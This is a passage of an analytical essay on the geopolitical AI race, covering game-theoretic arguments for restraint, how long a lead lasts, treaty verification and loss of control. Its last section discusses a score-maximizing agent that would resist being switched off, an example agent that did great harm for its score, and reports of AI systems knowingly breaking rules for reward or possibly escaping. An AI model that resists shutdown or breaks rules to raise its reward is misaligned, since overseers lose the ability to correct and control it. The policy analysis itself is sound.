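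Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. As the text describes their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back yields 10*p* on average and racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent, so even inspections that are far from perfect could give a state enough confidence to hold back.

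That result depends heavily on the figure of 2. Suppose instead that a clean, lasting victory is worth 12, slightly more than mutual restraint, and that war, loss of control or a coup is worth 0.

| Chance that racing alone ends in disaster | Value of racing alone | Confidence in the rival needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8 | No level is enough |
| 25% | 9 | 50% |
| 50% | 6 | 20% |
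| 75% | 3 | 12.5% |

With these invented values, a government that puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent will race even if it trusts its rival completely. Katzke and Futerman would reply that disaster is much more likely than that under their assumptions. But leaders can be inconsistent, believing in the prize while dismissing the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to regard superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence.

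Another objection to voluntary restraint, from Hendrycks and colleagues, is that armed forces want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, and that a treaty without the threat of force would be "toothless". Katzke and Futerman think the shared danger could be enough to enforce a treaty, since a rational state would cheat only if it expected the other to. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections too, but doubt governments will accept them until sabotage is a real possibility.

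### How long a lead would last

Racing, sabotage and a special treaty all make the most sense if the winner's advantage would be overwhelming and lasting. James Fearon, a political scientist cited by Rendall and colleagues, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. Delaney mentions that command networks can be cut off from the internet and that an attempt to disable every missile might still leave dozens of warheads. A state that can still destroy its rival's cities keeps its independence even if its AI is far behind.

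A lead might also be short. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that the United States and China were probably only months apart, and spies can steal a finished model. Hendrycks and Khoja argue, however, that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, could turn a lead of months into an enormous one. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes a marathon to spread AI through the economy rather than a sprint to a finish line, and in that marathon being second to a new model would seldom be fatal.

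Mistaken beliefs about the lead can still cause a war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute the danger of an all-out race to the belief that whoever gets there first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against an enemy's AI, so that it could survive coming second. This would weaken the reason to race without requiring an agreement with China, but it offers no protection against an AI that nobody controls.

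### How much rivals can see

The arguments of Katzke and Futerman and of Hendrycks and colleagues both depend on rival projects being visible, the first so that states can trust each other and the second so that states can find what to sabotage. For now, the largest data centres are easy to see from space, but it is harder to tell whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a superintelligence.

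The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, objects to arms control for AI because arms control works by counting weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology. It also thinks China, which is behind, would gain if everyone else slowed down. Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail, because inspectors would see too many military secrets. They want a treaty that covers only the few giant projects capable of producing superintelligence, since these have little to do with the rest of the economy. They admit that this will become harder if developers learn to spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware.

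Governments also have to judge whether their rival is racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, at least publicly. So far, they see less secrecy and looser controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. They note that Washington has repeatedly relaxed its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be surprising if the race were a matter of survival. But they fear that talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

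### Losing control of one's own AI

A nuclear war is dangerous to a state because its enemy can retaliate. A state that lost control of its AI would be in danger even if its enemy did nothing, and winning the AI race would not remove that danger. The loss of control would also threaten the enemy, which would have reason to object even if it trusted the winner's intentions.

A maximizing agent is especially likely to cause this problem because being switched off would end its chance of a higher score. The agent in the border example did great harm in pursuit of its score, but its government could still have stopped it. The conceptual essay *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* contrasts nuclear weapons, which people could control, with future weapons that might make decisions against their owners' wishes.

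Experts disagree about whether an advanced AI would turn on its makers, whereas nobody in 1961 doubted that a hydrogen bomb would explode. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. More direct evidence has appeared since then. Rendall and colleagues write that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, citing 2026 incident reports from OpenAI, the testing group METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. These failures involved systems well short of superintelligence, and they do not show how often a more capable one would escape.

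Fear of losing control of AI can also be an argument for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States could use part of a comfortable lead to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues answer that China might attack first, and that Washington might not use its lead for safety work. Hegseth gives them some support in his memorandum, where he treats delay as worse than imperfect alignment.

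Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate a risk of 10 per cent or more, over 30,000 times as high. Katzke and Futerman show how a government might come to accept such a risk. Suppose it sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not, with equally bad results. It will go ahead, knowing that it risks human extinction. An agreement could change its mind by bringing the 20 per cent chance below 10 per cent, even if cheating remained possible.
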